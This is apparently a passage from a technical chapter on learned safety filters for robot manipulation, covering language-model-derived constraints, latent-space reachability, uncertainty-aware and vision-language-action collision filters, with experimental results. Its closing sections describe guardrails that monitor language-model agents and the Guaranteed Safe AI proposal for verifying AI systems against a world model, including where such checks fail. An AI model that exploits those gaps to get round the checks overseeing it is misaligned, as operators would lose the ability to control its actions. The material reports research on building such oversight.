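The filters described so far, including the learned ones, need an engineer to define failure in measurable terms, such as the distance to an obstacle or contact between a robot's torso and the ground. Household robots face hazards that are hard to define this way. An arm holding a full cup above a laptop risks a spill even if it hits nothing and stays within its position and speed limits, but it could safely hold a dry sponge in the same place. An arm that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but nobody has usable equations for how a soft bag empties.

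Such hazards matter more now that engineers control robots with vision-language-action (VLA) policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One VLA policy can attempt many tasks, around objects its designers never listed. Researchers have therefore begun to learn the constraint as well as the controller, deriving the constraint from a language model's general knowledge or from recordings of failures.

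### Asking a language model what to avoid

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the constraints and an ordinary barrier filter to enforce them. Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth-camera images and labels each object in it. It then prompts GPT-4o about each object, given what the robot is holding. The answers specify which positions the robot must avoid (such as above or under the object), whether it should approach with caution, and whether the gripper may rotate.

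A program turns these answers into terms of the filter. To keep a cup from passing above a laptop, it copies the laptop's measured points to a height beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around the original and copied points. The forbidden region is a column rising from the laptop, and the barrier function h is positive outside it. Caution lowers the maximum rate at which h may fall. In one demonstration the normal limit was h² and the cautious limit h²/4, so at h = 0.4, h could fall by up to 0.16 per second normally and 0.04 with caution. The rotation rule is only a penalty, because a strict limit could leave the filter with no permitted action.

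People steered a robot arm through eight combinations of scene and held object, five times each. When the arm held a cup of water near a laptop and books, it violated at least one constraint 59 per cent of the time without a filter, and 42 per cent with a filter that enforced only geometric limits. With the language model's constraints added, the arm violated no constraints in any combination. In a kitchen, the same filter stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

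The absence of violations shows that the filter enforces the constraints it receives, but not that GPT-4o supplied the right ones. Brunke and colleagues tested GPT-4o's choices separately, on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When prompted about one relationship at a time, GPT-4o identified 99 per cent of the correct constraints, but only 60 per cent of those it returned were correct. The incorrect extras restrict the robot without making it less safe. When prompted for the whole list at once, it identified only 78 per cent of the correct constraints. These figures may be optimistic, since the team adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data. The scenes were also static. If somebody moved the laptop, the forbidden column would not move with it.

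### Reachability in a learned state space

A language model can list spilling as a hazard, but it has no way to calculate when a particular lift has gone too far. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learned this from recordings. For an open bag of Skittles, their method works as follows:

1. Record the robot handling the bag. They used 1,000 runs with random movements, 150 that lifted the bag without spilling and 150 that spilled.
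2. Train a world model. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and another network predicts the next latent state from the present one and the robot's action.
3. Label the images that show spilled sweets, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failures.
4. Find the states from which a spill is unavoidable, by solving V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }, where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a.
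5. In operation, predict where the proposed action leads. If V there is above a small threshold, let the action through. Otherwise apply the action that makes V largest.

Step 4 is the reachability sweep with a learned model in place of equations. The latent state for the bag has 98,304 numbers, too many to compute V on a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates V instead. Training takes place entirely inside the world model, so the robot spills no more sweets during this step. The equation has no adversary, unlike the game in ordinary reachability. If the world model's predictions are random, the method averages over them, so V does not protect against a worst-case disturbance.

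The value function V gives earlier warning of failure than the classifier. In one simulated run, a robot reaching for a block knocked against the two blocks beside it. V was negative by the 14th step, when the two blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect a failure until the 28th, when they had fallen over.

The method also did well on a simple simulated car, for which the exact solution can be computed on a grid. From 250 starting states in which a crash was avoidable, the policy that used images avoided it in 240. A policy trained the same way on the car's true position and heading avoided it in 246, so using images reduced performance only slightly.

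| Task | Runs per condition | Failures without filter | Failures with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block between two others, simulated | 50 | 18 | 10 |
| Lifting the bag, policy trained on bad grasps | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Lifting the bag, policy trained on good grasps | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is the most important because it comes from a real robot whose policy often spilled sweets without the filter. If the filter had no effect, a gap as wide as 11 spills against 4 would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four lost a single sweet and the worst lost 24 per cent of the bag, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85 per cent. The last row suggests that the filter does not interfere with a policy that is already safe.

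The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognises different bags as similar, but that predictions of how one kind of bag moves do not transfer to another. They also point out that the world model's training data must include spills for it to predict them. They say the filter assures only that the robot will try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

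### When the world model is wrong

A world model can make a dangerous action look safe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car heads into a failure region that the training data never covered, and the world model predicts that the car will next be in a different, safe location. A value function trained on such predictions will treat the region as safe.

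Their remedy, called UNISafe, is to treat uncertainty itself as a failure. Several networks, trained separately on the same recordings, each predict the next latent state, and the amount by which they disagree is u. The margin in step 4 becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the largest disagreement the filter tolerates and κ is a scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the networks disagree too much, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot enters them. Conformal prediction sets ε so that familiar runs rarely exceed it.

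They tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Finished safely | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the latent filter but overrode the policy five times as often. When a real arm replayed 50 recordings in which a Jenga tower had collapsed, the tower also fell less often with UNISafe than with the latent filter.

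Networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie* (September 2026), Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. The adaptive filter of Huriot and colleagues, which checks a network against its own later output, also failed, registering no error for several steps after the car reached the slippery zone.

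Cao and Bansal measure the world model's error directly at each step by comparing the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder computes from the new camera image. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, with the same adaptive rule as Huriot and colleagues. The filter then acts on the lowest value of V within that radius. When predictions are good, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like the original.

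In the hardware test, an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded successes and failures with four filters, 480 runs in all, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. All four prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out suddenly, only UNISafe and the new filter still did well. When the filters received delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. But the replayed movements could not respond to the filter, so the test shows little about whether a robot would go on to finish its task. In simulations where the policy did respond, UNISafe had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but the arm often stalled with it.

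The method's proven bound on prediction errors is weak. With the settings used in the hardware test, at least 75 per cent of runs should have prediction errors outside the radius at no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/N of their steps, where N is the number of steps in the run. In a 100-step run, that allows such errors at up to 62 steps. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and it doesn't limit how often the robot fails, for example by dropping tomatoes. Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal safety guarantee, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

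### How often large robot policies collide

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which a robot arm carries out 16 household tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. It also introduces AEGIS, a safety layer for VLA policies. A vision-language model picks out the most dangerous obstacle, and depth cameras locate it. AEGIS then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the gripper, and a barrier filter keeps the two apart. Hu and colleagues report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50 per cent and task success by nearly 10 per cent.

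They also prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both bodies. The second condition can easily fail, because their program removes noise by discarding the 20 per cent of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre. If those points belong to the handle of a jug, the ellipsoid may leave the handle outside, and the proof would then not apply.

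Vision-language models are also too slow to run at every time step, so filters of this kind identify the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get this information faster from the policy itself. A VLA network has many attention heads, components that weight some parts of an image more than others, and they found one that consistently gave most weight to the object the arm was about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. It updates all positions at every step, and reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats the whole scene as obstacles.

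They tested it with Physical Intelligence's VLA policy π0.5 and added moving obstacles. For comparison, they used a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table gives averages over four groups of tasks, calculated from their results.

| Obstacle | Filter | Any collision | Task finished | Finished without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | none | 88% | 55% | 12% |
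| | position fixed at start | 18% | 73% | 63% |
| | updated every step | 24% | 68% | 60% |
| In the path | none | 77% | 58% | 20% |
| | position fixed at start | 24% | 68% | 56% |
| | updated every step | 31% | 71% | 54% |
| Moving | none | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| | position fixed at start | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| | updated every step | 27% | 69% | 56% |

Without a filter, a policy that completes more than half its tasks hits something in about four out of five episodes. SafeLIBERO places obstacles where collisions are likely, so this collision rate does not apply to an ordinary kitchen. Filtering multiplies the share of tasks that the arm finishes without a collision by about three or more.

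At least a quarter of the filtered episodes still contain a collision, although barrier filters come with a proof that there should be none. Errors in locating objects cannot fully explain this, because the filter given an exact fixed position also had collisions when the obstacle stood still. One likely cause is that these filters protect only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

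With the updated filter, task success rose in seven of the twelve combinations of task group and obstacle and fell in five. It probably rises where a collision would otherwise have spoiled the task. In the group of long tasks, it fell with every type of obstacle, for example from 47 to 35 per cent with an obstacle in the path. These falls do not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues that filtering need not reduce performance, because π0.5 did not have a perfect filter and was not trained with one.

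Other designs put the constraint inside the policy. VLA policies such as π0.5 generate movements by refining random numbers in many small steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition during this refinement instead of correcting the finished action. It reports that the arm avoided collisions in 83 per cent of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 82 per cent of the tasks, both higher than with a barrier filter that corrected one action at a time. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model only during training, to score situations for a safety critic. The robot does not need to make slow queries to that model during operation, but the critic learns any mistakes in the scores.

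### Guardrails for language-model agents

Some of the same researchers have applied the idea to software. Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Ravi Pandya and colleagues, including Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac, argue that this is inadequate for agents that act over many steps, because refusing to act can also cause harm. For example, if an agent manages a shop's money and the rent is due, blocking a bad purchase still leaves the rent unpaid.

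One guardrail for language-model agents works like a safety filter. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate whether a catastrophe would still be avoidable after the agent's proposed action. If it might not be, the guardrail substitutes an action that leads back to safety. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while largely preserving their performance. Both settings have a simulator to practise in and a failure that is easy to recognise, whereas an agent that answers a company's email has neither.

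### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extends this approach to AI systems in general. It calls for a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In control terms, the world model is the dynamics with a disturbance bound, the specification is the constraint, and the proof is the certificate. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, around the idea.

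Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or society accurate enough for a proof about them to establish much about the real world. The candy bags show the same problem on a small scale. Even if a verifier had correctly proved that the filter of Nakamura and colleagues prevents every spill in its world model, according to its classifier, the M&M's would still have spilled onto the table. Learning the specification adds another gap, because the proof would count as safe any spill that the classifier mistakes for a safe scene.

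Defenders of the approach reply that every engineering guarantee depends on a model, and that an imperfect check can still measurably reduce failures. The robot experiments support them. One filter cut spills from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and another cut collisions with moving obstacles from 76 to 27 per cent, although no filter in this section has a guarantee whose assumptions hold up under close examination.

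Researchers could measure those reductions because spilled sweets and simulated collisions can safely be repeated. The proposal is partly meant to prevent catastrophes that must not happen even once, so researchers cannot compare how often they happen with and without the check. Any estimate of how much the check helps would have to come largely from the world model, whose accuracy is in dispute.
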